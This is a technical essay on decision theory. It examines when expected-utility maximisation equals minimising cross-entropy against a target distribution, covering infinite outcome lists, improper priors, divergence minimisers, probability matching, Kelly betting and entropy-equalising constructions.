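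We still have to choose m. Jaynes observed that if we know only the range of x, the formula makes p proportional to m, so he interpreted m as the distribution of someone completely ignorant of x. He then looked for symmetries to identify m. If y is a rate and we know nothing about the time scale, changing the unit of time should make no difference, and only a weighting proportional to 1/y has that property. This is equivalent to equal weights in ln y, so his argument would select the target centred on 0.

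This argument concerns what an observer doesn't know, and a utility function contains no information about that. An agent with constant utility has a target proportional to m, whatever m is. That agent is indifferent among all lotteries, so its choices can't reveal which m to use.

Comparisons between outcomes avoid the problem as long as the same weights apply throughout. Wentworth points out that specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, so information theorists specify it to some precision dx and ignore the term that depends only on dx. With equal cells of width 0.01 and the standard normal target, a value near 0 has a code length of about 5.52 nats and one near 1 about 6.02. Making the cells a tenth as wide adds 2.30 nats to both code lengths, so the difference stays at 0.5 nats.

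### Infinite lists

On a finite list, Z is always finite. But if an agent is indifferent among infinitely many outcomes and gives them all utility 0, each outcome contributes exp(0) = 1 to Z, so Z is infinite at every α. The agent then has no target, because no probability distribution can give every outcome on an infinite list the same probability.

This is a counterexample to Ortega and Braun's Theorem 2 as stated, since a constant has the upper limit that the theorem requires. Their proof divides by the sum of the exponentials without showing that the sum is finite. Adding the condition that the sum is finite repairs the theorem.

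How quickly utility falls along the list decides whether the condition holds. In the table, n runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on.

| Utility of outcome n | Values of α with a finite Z |
|---|---|
| −n | every α above 0 |
| −2 ln n | α above ½ |
| −ln ln(n + 2) | none |
| 0 | none |
| n | none |

For utility −2 ln n the exponentials are n^(−2α), and their sum converges only if α is greater than ½. At α = 1 the sum is π²/6 ≈ 1.645, and the first three target probabilities are 0.608, 0.152 and 0.068. At α = ½ the sum is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so the exponentials can't be normalised into a target distribution. Halving α on a finite list always left a valid target, but on this infinite list it can leave none.

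Z is finite only if the exponentials shrink to zero, so utility must fall without limit as the list goes on. Even this isn't enough, because the utility in the third row, −ln ln(n + 2), falls without limit but too slowly for Z to be finite. If an agent has a target on an infinite list, only finitely many outcomes lie above any given level of utility, so the agent has a best outcome.

That requirement conflicts with a natural extension of the independence axiom to lotteries with infinitely many prizes. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, compares two infinite mixtures with matching probabilities. Under his principle, if every component of the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, the first mixture is at least as good overall, and it is strictly better if some component with positive probability is strictly better. Russell notes that,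 given the Archimedean axiom, which plays the role of continuity, this principle holds exactly when bounded real utilities represent the preferences. Bounded utilities cannot fall without limit, so with equal weights an agent that satisfies both the axiom and the principle has no target on an infinite list at any α.

Even when an agent has a target on such a list, some lotteries have infinite cross-entropy against it. Suppose utility is −2 ln n, α = 1, and a lottery yields outcome 4 with probability ½, outcome 16 with probability ¼, outcome 256 with probability ⅛, and so on, squaring the outcome number and halving the probability each time. Each prize adds 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386 nats to the average of 2 ln n, so the cross-entropy is infinite, and by that measure the lottery is worse than every one of its prizes. This is a negative version of the St Petersburg game, in which the expected prize is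 infinite although every possible prize is finite. Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that people with St Petersburg preferences cannot give the gamble any value that an outcome could have.

A reference measure with a finite total avoids the divergence. If outcome n has weight 2^(−n), for example, any utility function with an upper limit has a target at every α. But the indifferent agent's target is then just the weights themselves, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

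Large finite lists don't have this problem. A reader posting as tailcalled described someone speeding up a slow program on a server, which frees capacity for a wide range of useful but unknown tasks. The good states of the server may then be more varied than the bad ones, so the code has to give the bad ones extra-long strings. The reader suspected that the resulting weights could have an infinite sum. But a server with finite memory has finitely many memory states, so a proper target exists whatever string lengths the code uses.

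### Utility without an upper limit

The discussion under *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* covers the case in the last row of the table, where utility equals n. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out there that typical utility functions, such as the number of paperclips or pleasure minus pain, have no upper or lower limit, whereas a description can't be shorter than zero bits. An agent that minimises description length should therefore have a best possible state, but an agent that always wants more paperclips has none.

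Rohin Shah answered that a higher ceiling on utility requires a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimised it. He suggested that if the world has room for only 10 paperclips, the unoptimised state might take 100 bits to describe and the best state 1 bit. With room for 10^100 paperclips, the unoptimised state might take 10^101 bits and the best state still 1 bit.

Wentworth made this precise by using a finite list of outcomes. Utility equals the number of paperclips X, which can be 0, 1, …, n − 1, and n is then allowed to grow. The code length of X is ln Z_n − αX, where Z_n = (exp(αn) − 1)/(exp(α) − 1). At α = 1 the numbers are as follows.

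| Number of states n | Code length of 0 paperclips (nats) | Code length of 5 paperclips | Code length of the best state | Target probability of fewer than 10 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.459 | 4.459 | 0.459 | 1 |
| 20 | 19.459 | 14.459 | 0.459 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 99.459 | 94.459 | 0.459 | about 10^(−39) |

Shah's description is right for every finite n. Without a cut-off, each number of paperclips has an infinite code length, but the code for 5 paperclips is always exactly 5 nats shorter than the code for none. Wentworth therefore drops the infinite term ln Z_n and keeps −αX, which measures each outcome against a common reference point. He calls the weights exp(αX) an improper distribution, the statisticians' term for weights whose sum is infinite, and says Bayesians usually know how to handle these.

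This preserves the comparisons. The relative length −αX has no lower limit, so there is no best state, just as Kokotajlo's paperclip enthusiast requires. But −αX is no longer the length of any message. Sonata Green gave a short proof of this for codes with whole numbers of symbols. If the string for n paperclips has length E, the string for n + 1 must be shorter, the string for n + 2 shorter still, and so on. Only E lengths are less than E, so the code runs out of lengths within E + 1 steps.

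Bioche and Druilhet (2016), in *Approximation of improper priors*, study sequences of probability distributions that approach an improper limit once each distribution is multiplied by a suitable constant. They show that restricting an improper distribution to ever larger sets and normalising, as Wentworth does, always produces such a sequence, and that the limit is unique except for its overall scale. For paperclips, the constants are the Z_n. Changing the scale adds the same amount to every relative code length, so comparisons between them are well defined.

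Bioche and Druilhet also prove that the constants must go to infinity and that the probability of any bounded region goes to zero. In the last column of the table, for example, the target probability of having fewer than any fixed number of paperclips goes to zero as the cut-off increases. In the limit every individual outcome has probability zero, and these probabilities do not add up to 1. The phrase "trying to make the world look like a particular model" then refers to nothing, because the limit is not a probability distribution.

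The appeal to Bayesian practice helps only in part. Statisticians can often use an improper prior because they multiply it by the likelihood of the data, and the product may have a finite sum. The target in a decision problem is not multiplied by a likelihood, so it remains improper. Not all statisticians accept the limiting argument either. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) calls the claim that improper priors are limits of proper ones a "common excuse" for using them.

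Relative code lengths stay the same in Wentworth's limit because the utilities don't change as the list of outcomes grows. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (2026) gives a contrasting example, a sequence of distributions that keeps a constant share of its probability on one point and spreads the rest ever more thinly. Its limit, in Bioche and Druilhet's sense, puts all the weight on that point. If a target puts half its probability on A and spreads the other half evenly over n other outcomes, the code lengths of A and each other outcome differ by ln n. This difference grows without limit as n increases, so the sequence of targets does not describe a single set of preferences.

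Even fixed relative lengths can have an infinite average. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2^k units of utility if that happens on toss k. The average relative code length is minus infinity. It is also minus infinity in the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule due to Mark Colyvan that distinguishes the two games by subtracting their utilities toss by toss before averaging. This gives Petrograd an advantage of exactly 1 unit of utility, or α nats of code length. Like Wentworth's rule, Colyvan's avoids the infinities by subtracting first, but applying it requires knowing which prizes go with the same run of tosses, while cross-entropy uses only each option's distribution p.

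### Outcomes with zero target probability

A very low utility causes none of these difficulties, because its exponential is close to zero but still positive. A target probability of exactly zero corresponds to a utility of minus infinity, so no real-valued utility function produces one. In Ortega and Braun's scheme, only an impossible event has a reward of minus infinity, and no lottery can yield such a reward. Rounding can also produce zeros. At α = 400, the target probability of C in the running example is about exp(−800), which standard double-precision arithmetic stores as 0.

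Suppose the target assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to outcomes A, B and C. Getting A for certain has a cross-entropy of 0.357, getting B for certain has 1.204, and any lottery with a chance of C has infinite cross-entropy. Since B ranks between A and C, the continuity axiom requires some lottery over A and C to be exactly as good as B. None is, because a lottery with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B, and a lottery with any chance of C is infinitely worse than B.

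The agent also violates independence. It prefers A to B, but it is indifferent between an even chance of A or C and an even chance of B or C, because both have infinite cross-entropy. It is also indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance of C and C for certain. A more sensible agent of this kind would first minimise the probability of C and then use code lengths for A and B to break ties. That rule satisfies independence and gives up only continuity, but it needs two numbers for each lottery, compared in order, and a single target distribution supplies only one. Russell proves that sequences of bounded numbers compared in this way can represent any preferences that satisfy his infinite version of independence.

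Replacing the zero with a tiny probability restores continuity but greatly weakens the agent's aversion to C. If C has a target probability of one in a billion, its code length is 20.7 nats, only about 20 nats more than A's. The agent would then give up a guaranteed B for a gamble on A with up to a 4.2 per cent chance of C. Because utility depends on the logarithm of the target probability, C's target probability would have to be roughly exp(−850,000) for the agent to refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of C in this choice.

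Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* bears on whether an agent can reserve the zero for catastrophes and treat everything else normally. It considers a decision-maker who maximises some continuous value, such as lifetime income, when there is no uncertainty. Stefánsson argues that, given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, such a person cannot accept continuity in easy cases and also hold the common intuition against it for catastrophes. Stefánsson also explores an even weaker continuity condition that is compatible with that intuition.

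## Checking whether the agent matches the target or only favours its peak

If an agent could produce any distribution of outcomes and wanted the world to resemble its target distribution, it would produce the target itself. An expected utility maximiser with the same freedom would instead make its favourite outcome certain. Wentworth's description of such an agent as making the world look like a model is therefore misleading, unless something prevents the agent from making outcomes more predictable. Two other objectives built from the same p and q do lead an agent to copy its target, and either is easy to mistake for the cross-entropy that corresponds to expected utility.

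### The best distribution under each objective

The target q is fixed, and the agent chooses p to minimise the cross-entropy H(p,q), the divergence KL(p‖q) or the reversed cross-entropy

H(q,p) = −Σ q(x) ln p(x).

Only H(p,q) corresponds to expected utility. It is an average of code lengths, so it can't be smaller than the shortest code length, and it equals that length only if p puts all its probability on outcomes with the shortest code. The best p therefore puts all its probability on the peak of the target, the outcome with the highest utility. If several outcomes tie for the peak, every lottery among them is equally good.

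An agent that can choose any distribution p and minimises KL(p‖q) will match the target q, which brings the divergence to zero. An agent that minimises H(q,p) will also match the target, because H(q,p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p) and the agent can't change H(q).

In the running example, with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and α = 1, the target is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

| Option | Expected utility | H(p,q) | KL(p‖q) | H(q,p) |
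|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 2 | 0.408 | 0.408 | infinite |
| 98% A, 1% B, 1% C | 1.97 | 0.438 | 0.326 | 1.555 |
| 73% A, 27% B | 1.73 | 0.677 | 0.094 | infinite |
| Lottery equal to the target | 1.575 | 0.832 | 0 | 0.832 |
| B for certain | 1 | 1.408 | 1.408 | infinite |
| Even chance of A or C | 1 | 1.408 | 0.714 | infinite |
| Equal chances of A, B and C | 1 | 1.408 | 0.309 | 1.099 |

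Only the H(p,q) column ranks the options in the same order as expected utility. The last column is infinite for any lottery that leaves out an outcome, because the target gives every outcome some probability and a code designed for that lottery has no string for the missing one. An agent minimising H(q,p) would therefore prefer a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of C to getting A for certain, as long as the lottery also gave A and B some chance each.

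Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* splits cross-entropy into the entropy of p and the divergence of p from the target, and describes the agent as reducing both. An anonymous reader pointed out that an agent able to impose any distribution would make the best outcome certain, which brings the entropy to zero. The two terms therefore need no balancing, unlike bias and variance in statistics, where reducing one tends to increase the other. Wentworth agreed that he had not intended such a balance, but replied that the divergence term still determines which outcome the agent makes certain.

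He is right about that. Every certain outcome has zero entropy, so their ranking depends only on divergence, and A has the smallest. But if an agent starts from a copy of the target and moves to A for certain, it makes the world less like its target, increasing divergence from 0 to 0.408. The move lowers cross-entropy only because entropy falls by more, from 0.832 to 0.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, show the same contrast for a continuous variable. They call maximising the average of ln q(x) the "evidence objective" and minimising KL(p‖q) the "divergence objective". Their target was the sum of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4, with variances of 1 and 0.4. They fitted a distribution made of two bell curves with adjustable means and variances. Under the evidence objective, the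 fitted distribution collapsed to a very sharp spike at the target's mode. Under the divergence objective, it matched the target almost exactly.

The spike has no best width for minimising cross-entropy, because making it narrower always brings the cross-entropy slightly closer to its minimum. But the divergence goes to infinity as the spike narrows, with each halving of an already narrow spike adding almost ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

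### The value of unpredictability

Substituting the formula for the target into KL(p‖q) and dividing by α gives

KL(p‖q)/α = (ln Z)/α − E_p[u] − H(p)/α.

The first term is the same for every option, so a divergence minimiser maximises expected utility plus H(p)/α, a bonus for unpredictability. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, paraphrase the objective as "optimize a function but don't be too confident."

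The bonus can be large. Suppose the agent must choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability t and C otherwise. An expected utility maximiser takes the gamble when t is above one half. At α = 1, a divergence minimiser takes it when t is above about 0.23. At that threshold, the worst outcome is more than three times as likely as the best.

Changing α never changes what an expected utility maximiser does, but it changes how much expected utility a divergence minimiser will give up for a less predictable outcome. When α is below ln 2, a divergence minimiser would choose an even chance of A or C over A for certain. At α = 0.5, for example, the divergence is 0.487 for the even chance and 0.680 for A for certain.

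At the other extreme, Millidge and colleagues and Hafner and colleagues observe that the two objectives converge as the target becomes sharply peaked. Entropy lies between 0 and ln n for n outcomes, so the bonus can outweigh at most (ln n)/α units of expected utility. With three outcomes, this limit falls from 1.10 at α = 1 to 0.22 at α = 5. A divergence minimiser free to choose any distribution gives up 0.425 units at α = 1 and 0.007 at α = 5.

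The convergence is complete only in the limit. At every finite α, a divergence minimiser faced with a tie between B for certain and an even chance of A or C prefers the even chance by exactly ln 2 nats.

A divergence minimiser's choice also depends on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose again that the list includes 100 variants of C as separate outcomes. At α = 1, choosing A for certain has a divergence of 2.701 nats. Choosing uniformly among the variants of C has a code length of 4.701 nats and an entropy of ln 100 ≈ 4.605 nats, so its divergence is 0.096 nats. The divergence minimiser therefore prefers a random variant of the worst outcome to the best outcome, while an expected utility maximiser still picks A.

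### Why no utility function fits a divergence minimiser

One might hope to describe a divergence minimiser as an expected utility maximiser with some other utility function. The lottery with a 73 per cent chance of A and a 27 per cent chance of B rules this out. Its divergence is 0.094, compared with 0.408 for A and 1.408 for B, so a divergence minimiser strictly prefers the mixture to both of its prizes. But if v is any utility function over outcomes, the expected utility of the mixture is

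0.73 v(A) + 0.27 v(B),

which lies between v(A) and v(B) and can't exceed both.

The agent's preferences violate the independence axiom. The agent prefers A to B, so independence implies that replacing the 27 per cent chance of B with a 27 per cent chance of A can't make the lottery worse. But the replacement turns the mixture into A for certain, which the agent likes less. The other three axioms hold. A divergence minimiser gives each lottery a single number, so its preferences are complete and transitive. If there are finitely many outcomes and the target gives each a positive probability, that number changes smoothly with the lottery's probabilities, so continuity holds.

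The entropy term causes the breach. Expected utility is linear in p, so a mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of its parts' expected utilities, and cross-entropy averages in the same way. The average divergence of A and B, weighted 73 to 27, is 0.6765 nats. A and B are certainties with zero entropy, but mixing them creates a lottery with an entropy of 0.5822 nats. Subtracting this from the average gives the mixture a divergence of 0.0943 nats.

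A divergence minimiser maximises the average of ln q(x) − ln p(x), so if outcome x had a utility, it would be ln q(x) − ln p(x). This falls as x becomes more likely, but a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility cannot depend on the outcome's probability in the lottery that produced it.

0.094 is also the code length of the event "A or B" under the target. In general, an agent restricted to outcomes in a set S minimises its divergence by copying the target's proportions within S, and the resulting divergence is −ln q(S). The code length of a merged event therefore correctly measures the value, to a divergence minimiser, of being free to randomise within the event, although it gives the wrong ranking for an expected utility maximiser.

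A divergence minimiser can also want to repeat a lottery as soon as it has a result. Suppose it tosses a weighted coin to choose between A and B, and the coin selects B. The agent now faces B for certain, with a divergence of 1.408, and would rather toss again. It would also want to toss again if the coin had selected A. It has no reason to stop unless it commits to the first result or counts only the probabilities it held before the toss. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need the coin, because no lottery between A and B has a higher expected utility than the better of the two.

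Hafner and colleagues nevertheless regard a distribution as the more general kind of goal, arguing that every system has a distribution of outcomes but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. If a system is free to produce any distribution and settles on a 60–40 split between two outcomes, it is optimal for a divergence minimiser with a 60–40 target, but optimal for an expected utility maximiser only if the two outcomes tie for best. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that a divergence can describe any settled system trivially, by taking whatever the system does as its target. We can't infer from such a fit what the system would do with other options.

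The framework can reproduce expected utility, but only with a target that changes from option to option and so is no longer a fixed description of how the world should look. For each p, the target is exp(u(x)) multiplied by p(x), without normalisation. The two copies of p cancel inside the logarithm, and the divergence becomes −E_p[u]. The target has to stay unnormalised because, if its weights had to add up to 1, every certain outcome would have a divergence of zero and the agent would be indifferent between A and C.

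### Probability matching in people

Millidge and colleagues suggest that people sometimes behave like divergence minimisers. In a standard experiment, a subject repeatedly chooses between an option that gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and one that gives a reward 10 per cent of the time. Always choosing the first option earns the most rewards on average. But subjects often choose the second about 10 per cent of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. This earns a reward in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of trials, compared with 90 per cent for always choosing the first.

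Psychologists have often treated probability matching as a mistake. Millidge and colleagues argue that it follows from minimising a divergence, and that the benefits of the exploration this encourages may outweigh its drawbacks in environments that change over time.

The explanation depends on an unstated choice of target. If the two outcomes are "reward" and "no reward", with utilities 1 and 0, a divergence minimiser aims to receive rewards as often as the target specifies. It produces the 90–10 pattern only when the target gives "reward" a probability of 0.82, which requires α ≈ 1.52. When α is above ln 9 ≈ 2.20, the agent always chooses the better option, and as α approaches 0 it splits its choices evenly. If the outcomes are instead the two options themselves, the target has to be 90–10 from the start. Divergence minimisation is therefore compatible with probability matching but predicts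 it only for particular targets. Evidence that subjects' choices shift with the size of the reward, as a fixed α implies, would support the explanation more strongly than the matching pattern alone.

### Swapping the two distributions

Minimising H(q,p) instead of H(p,q) can reverse an agent's choices, as a discussion of active inference illustrates. In *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, Alexander (2018) was puzzled about how a probability distribution could express a goal such as maximising paperclips. He wondered whether a world with many paperclips would get a probability of 100 per cent, and what a world with five would get.

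The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments with the exponential formula, in which each additional paperclip multiplies the probability of a world by the same factor. Someone who wants paperclips more strongly uses a larger factor. He added that maximising the expected log-probability of the world is then exactly the same as maximising expected utility.

A reader posting as vV_Vv disputed this with a numerical example. Two states of the world have utilities 0.001 and 0. One action leads to the better state with probability 0.99, and the other leads to it with probability 0.5. The first action has the higher expected utility, but vV_Vv calculated cross-entropies of 2.31 nats for the first and 0.69 for the second, so minimising cross-entropy favours the second.

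The target is the first argument in these cross-entropies. It is almost even, with probabilities of 0.50025 and 0.49975. The full comparison at α = 1 follows.

| Chance of the better state | Expected utility | H(p,q) | KL(p‖q) | H(q,p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00099 | 0.69266 | 0.637 | 2.306 |
| 0.5 | 0.00050 | 0.69315 | 0.0000001 | 0.693 |

With p as the first argument of the cross-entropy, the first action is better by 0.00049 nats, which is exactly its advantage in expected utility. The margin is tiny because the agent is almost indifferent between the states, but the ranking is correct. The other two objectives both favour the even chance because it nearly matches the target.

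vV_Vv acknowledged that reversing the distributions would give the right answer, but objected that this is not how inference normally works. That is true when someone fits a model to fixed data, but in a decision the outcomes follow p, so the average has to run over p. Christiano's wording left room for the confusion. An expected log-probability "under this distribution" could mean that the target supplies the logarithm, as he needed, or that it supplies the average, as vV_Vv assumed.

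vV_Vv also objected that multiplying utility by a constant changes the target while leaving the preferences the same. With p in front this is harmless, and the first action wins at every α. A divergence minimiser would switch to the first action only when α exceeded about 1,300, and an agent minimising H(q,p) only when it exceeded about 1,745.

Christiano replied that behaviour depends on preferences together with a temperature, and he agreed that his formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy. He was wrong to agree, because the formulation he had given averages over actual outcomes and contains no bonus for entropy. The claim would be correct for KL divergence.

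In the same discussion, Eli Sennesh, who worked in a lab connected to Friston's branch of neuroscience, suggested reading a goal as a statement of how often one wants to see each outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that utility functions don't have that form, since they measure only how good each outcome is. Another reader, posting as Bird Concept, gave the example of a person for whom apples are worth 3 units and oranges 1, with no diminishing returns. That person wants only apples, not a mix of 75 per cent apples and 25 per cent oranges.

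An agent that values an orange at 1 unit prefers it to nothing, but can still always take an apple when both are on offer. This answers Sennesh's question of why someone who wants only apples would spend money on oranges. Sennesh's reading fits an agent that minimises divergence, although even that agent would aim for 75% apples and 25% oranges only at α ≈ 0.55. At α = 1 it would aim for 88% apples and 12% oranges.

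The commenter's warning about Ruthenis's wording in *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* concerns the same ambiguity, since cross-entropy "between" two distributions doesn't specify which one the average is taken over. The commenter instead described the agent as putting as much probability as possible on the target's mode.

An agent that can choose any p favours only the target's peak, but an agent with limited options may not. Suppose the agent must choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of A and a 55 per cent chance of C. A is the target's peak, and only the gamble gives it any probability. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 and B has 1, so the agent takes B. Its choice depends on the utilities of all the outcomes, including those away from the peak.

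### Bettors who match their stakes to their beliefs

The commenter under *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* added that geometric expected utility maximisation, unlike the ordinary kind, does make the real distribution similar to the target. A geometric maximiser ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of their payoffs, which must be positive, or equivalently by the expected logarithm of the payoff. When asked to explain, the commenter withdrew the claim, since geometric maximisers also put as much probability as they can on the highest payoff. The commenter explained that matching arises when they divide payoffs among outcomes whose probabilities are already fixed, as when choosing bets.

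A choice between apples and oranges shows why the original claim fails. If the payoffs are 3 for apples and 1 for oranges, a geometric maximiser's utilities are ln 3 and ln 1, and exponentiating them at α = 1 gives a target of 75–25. But the geometric maximiser chooses apples for certain, because that has a geometric mean of 3, while a 75–25 lottery has a geometric mean of only 2.28.

Betting is different because the bettor does not control the outcome. Suppose she believes that outcome x has probability b(x). She divides her wealth into stakes s(x) that add up to 1, and each dollar staked on x returns o(x) dollars if x happens. With logarithmic utility, her expected utility is

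Σ b(x) ln( s(x)o(x) ) = Σ b(x) ln o(x) − H(b,s).

The first sum doesn't depend on her stakes, so she minimises H(b,s). The average is taken over her beliefs, which are fixed, and the stakes she controls are inside the logarithm. vV_Vv used this order, which is correct here. The minimum is at s = b, so she divides her wealth in proportion to her beliefs. Gamblers call this strategy Kelly betting, after John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs who published it in 1956.

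She gives the coin from the earlier market example a 3/4 chance of heads. If a bookmaker offers even odds on it, the possibilities include these.

| Share staked on heads (rest on tails) | Expected wealth | Expected log of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 1.50 | minus infinity |

A bettor who cares only about expected wealth stakes everything on heads. The logarithmic bettor avoids this because a single tail would leave her with nothing. As long as the odds are fair, her stakes don't depend on them. If heads returned only 1.2 times the stake and tails returned 6 times, which is also fair, she would still put three quarters on heads and one quarter on tails, so she would gain from tails and lose from heads. If the bookmaker takes a cut, she may do better to keep some of her wealth out of the bet.

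Exact matching also requires logarithmic utility. A bettor whose utility is the square root of wealth chooses stakes proportional to b(x)²o(x), which at even odds means 90 per cent on heads. She is less averse to risk than a bettor with logarithmic utility, so she stakes more on the likelier outcome.

The Kelly bettor matches her stakes to her beliefs about the coin. Neither the stakes nor the beliefs are the target distribution derived from her utility function, which is defined over amounts of wealth and gives the largest amount the highest probability. If she could choose the coin as well as the stakes, she would choose one that always lands heads and bet all her money on heads.

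## Holding entropy fixed so that the two objectives agree

Cross-entropy exceeds KL divergence by H(p), the entropy of the option. If every available option has the same entropy, the two differ by a constant, and the option with the highest expected utility also has the smallest divergence from the target. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth uses this fact to defend his claim that an expected utility maximiser makes the world look like a model. He proposes two ways to make the entropies equal, one that appeals to thermodynamics and one that adds variables to the description of each outcome.

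Wentworth introduces the physical case as one where entropy "cannot be reduced", but a lower limit on entropy isn't enough, because the argument needs the options' entropies to be equal or very nearly equal. Suppose that no option in the running example can have an entropy below 0.6 nats. The agent must choose between a copy of the target, with entropy 0.832, and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.8 and B and C with probability 0.1 each, with entropy 0.639. An expected utility maximiser takes the lottery, because its expected utility is 1.7, compared with 1.575 for the copy. A divergence minimiser takes the copy, because its divergence from the target is 0, compared with 0.069 for the lottery.

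### Conservation in a closed system

The microstate of a classical system is the position and velocity of every particle in it. If the system is isolated, the laws of mechanics take different microstates to different microstates, so they can move probability around but can't concentrate it. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, state that the Gibbs entropy, the entropy of a probability distribution over microstates, stays constant under these laws and under any one-to-one map that preserves volume in the space of microstates. The same holds for its quantum counterpart, the von Neumann entropy.

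This claim is about one system over time, whereas Wentworth's argument compares options. The claim also holds across options if they all start from the same distribution over microstates, as they do when a causal decision theorist compares interventions. An evidential decision theorist conditions on the choice, so two options can start with different entropies.

Even with a common start, entropy is conserved only for the whole system. For example, suppose an object can be in state A or C, and its surroundings in state 0 or 1. At first the object is equally likely to be in either state, and the surroundings are in state 0. The agent can do nothing or perform a swap, which exchanges (C, 0) and (A, 1) and leaves the other two combinations unchanged.

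| Option | Final states, each with probability ½ | Entropy of object (nats) | Entropy of surroundings | Entropy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | (A, 0) and (C, 0) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Swap | (A, 0) and (A, 1) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The swap is reversible and conserves total entropy, but it makes the object's state certain. If the agent cares only about the object, its options lead to different entropies for the object's state, so the two objectives can still disagree.

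Wentworth's *Generalized Heat Engine* contains a larger example. Someone has many coins, each with a 0.2 chance of heads, and wants to use a reversible transformation to make some of them almost certain to show heads. The other coins must carry all the information in the original collection, which is 0.72 bits per coin. With 1000 coins that is about 722 bits, so roughly 278 coins can become nearly certain to show heads while the remaining 722 become nearly fair.

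Physics does put a price on such a transfer. Esposito, Lindenberg and Van den Broeck (2009), in *Entropy production as correlation between system and reservoir*, derived an exact account for a system connected to heat reservoirs that start in equilibrium and uncorrelated with it. The entropy of everything together is constant, while the system's own entropy changes by

ΔS = (entropy production) − Σ (heat absorbed by each reservoir)/kT,

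where T is the reservoir's initial temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The production term is itself a KL divergence, from the actual joint state to one in which the system is uncorrelated with reservoirs still in their initial state, so it is never negative. Lowering the system's entropy by ln 2 therefore requires sending at least kT ln 2 of heat into a reservoir, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. A builder can easily afford to make a house more predictable by warming the air.

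Leon Lang's review of Wentworth's essay summarised the physical argument as saying that thermodynamics prevents anyone from influencing the entropy in our world. This is true of the microstates of a closed system, but not of most things people have preferences about. The argument also fails if the whole system is described coarsely, by its temperature and visible arrangement. *Hamiltonian Heat Baths, Coarse-Graining and Irreversibility* (2025) notes that the entropies of coarse-grained approximations to the distribution follow a second law, even though the Gibbs entropy of the exact distribution is constant.

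The remaining possibility is to treat each microstate of the closed system as a separate outcome. The entropies are then equal and the argument is valid. Phase-space volume, which the dynamics preserve, can serve as the reference measure. But the resulting target depends on how many microstates correspond to each visible situation, as it did when C came in 100 variants. Goldstein and colleagues say that thermal equilibrium typically takes up more than 99.99 per cent of the volume at a given energy. Suppose the microstates containing a house fill 0.01 per cent of the volume and have utility 2, and all others have utility 0. At α = 1 the target gives the house a probability of about 0.07 per cent.

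Real volume ratios are far more extreme. The Boltzmann entropy of a visible situation is k times the logarithm of the volume of microstates that realise it, so a situation with 1 joule per kelvin less entropy than another has a volume smaller by a factor of about exp(7 × 10^22). Unless α is enormous, the target puts nearly all its probability on highly disordered situations. The agent would still build the house, since its choices depend only on expected utility, but this would not make the world look like the target in any ordinary sense.

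### Adding variables until the entropies are equal

Wentworth's second route works for any finite list of outcomes and doesn't rely on physics. In his example, an agent chooses whether a coin or a die determines the result. Suppose the sides of the coin are marked 1 and 2, and the agent gets utility ½ from a 1 or a 2 and nothing from any other number. The expected utility is 0.5 for the coin and 0.167 for the die, so an expected utility maximiser flips the coin. At α = 1 the divergence is 0.794 for the coin and 0.029 for the die, so a divergence minimiser rolls the die.

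Now suppose the coin flip and the die roll both happen whatever the agent does, and the agent chooses only which of them sets the number. A full outcome lists the coin's result, the die's result and the number. Its entropy is ln 12 ≈ 2.485 nats under either choice, because the two results and the agent's choice determine the number. The target over full outcomes keeps each number's old probability and spreads it evenly over the 12 combinations of coin and die results. The divergences become 1.488 nats for the coin and 1.821 nats for the die, so the coin's is now lower by a third of a nat, which equals its lead in expected utility.

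The total entropy is the same whichever device sets the number, because the device that the agent doesn't use still contributes its own entropy. The coin's 0.693 nats and the die's 1.792 add up to 2.485.

Lang wrote that he did not fully understand why this trick always works. In the comments, Edouard Harris set out a formal version. He attaches an extra variable to each outcome and imposes these conditions:

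- Under every option, the extra variable is independent of the original outcome, and the original outcome keeps its probabilities.
- The enlarged target is the original target multiplied by a uniform distribution over the values of the extra variable.

Harris concluded that the agent's choices stay the same and that every option now has the same entropy. Wentworth replied that the construction was correct and that one could equally leave the target unchanged and apply it only to the original part of each outcome.

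The first conclusion follows from the conditions. If the extra variable has k values, every cross-entropy rises by ln k, so the ranking doesn't change. The second doesn't follow. Attaching a fair coin to every option satisfies all of Harris's conditions, but it raises every entropy by the same 0.693 nats and leaves the options as unequal as before. The construction needs a further condition, that the extra variable's entropy offsets that of the original outcome:

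(entropy of the extra variable) = h − H(p),

where h is the same for every option. On a list of n outcomes this is always possible. We can set h to ln n and give the extra variable n values, since the entropy of such a variable can be anything from 0 to ln n. On an infinite list the entropies of the options may have no upper limit, in which case no finite h will do.
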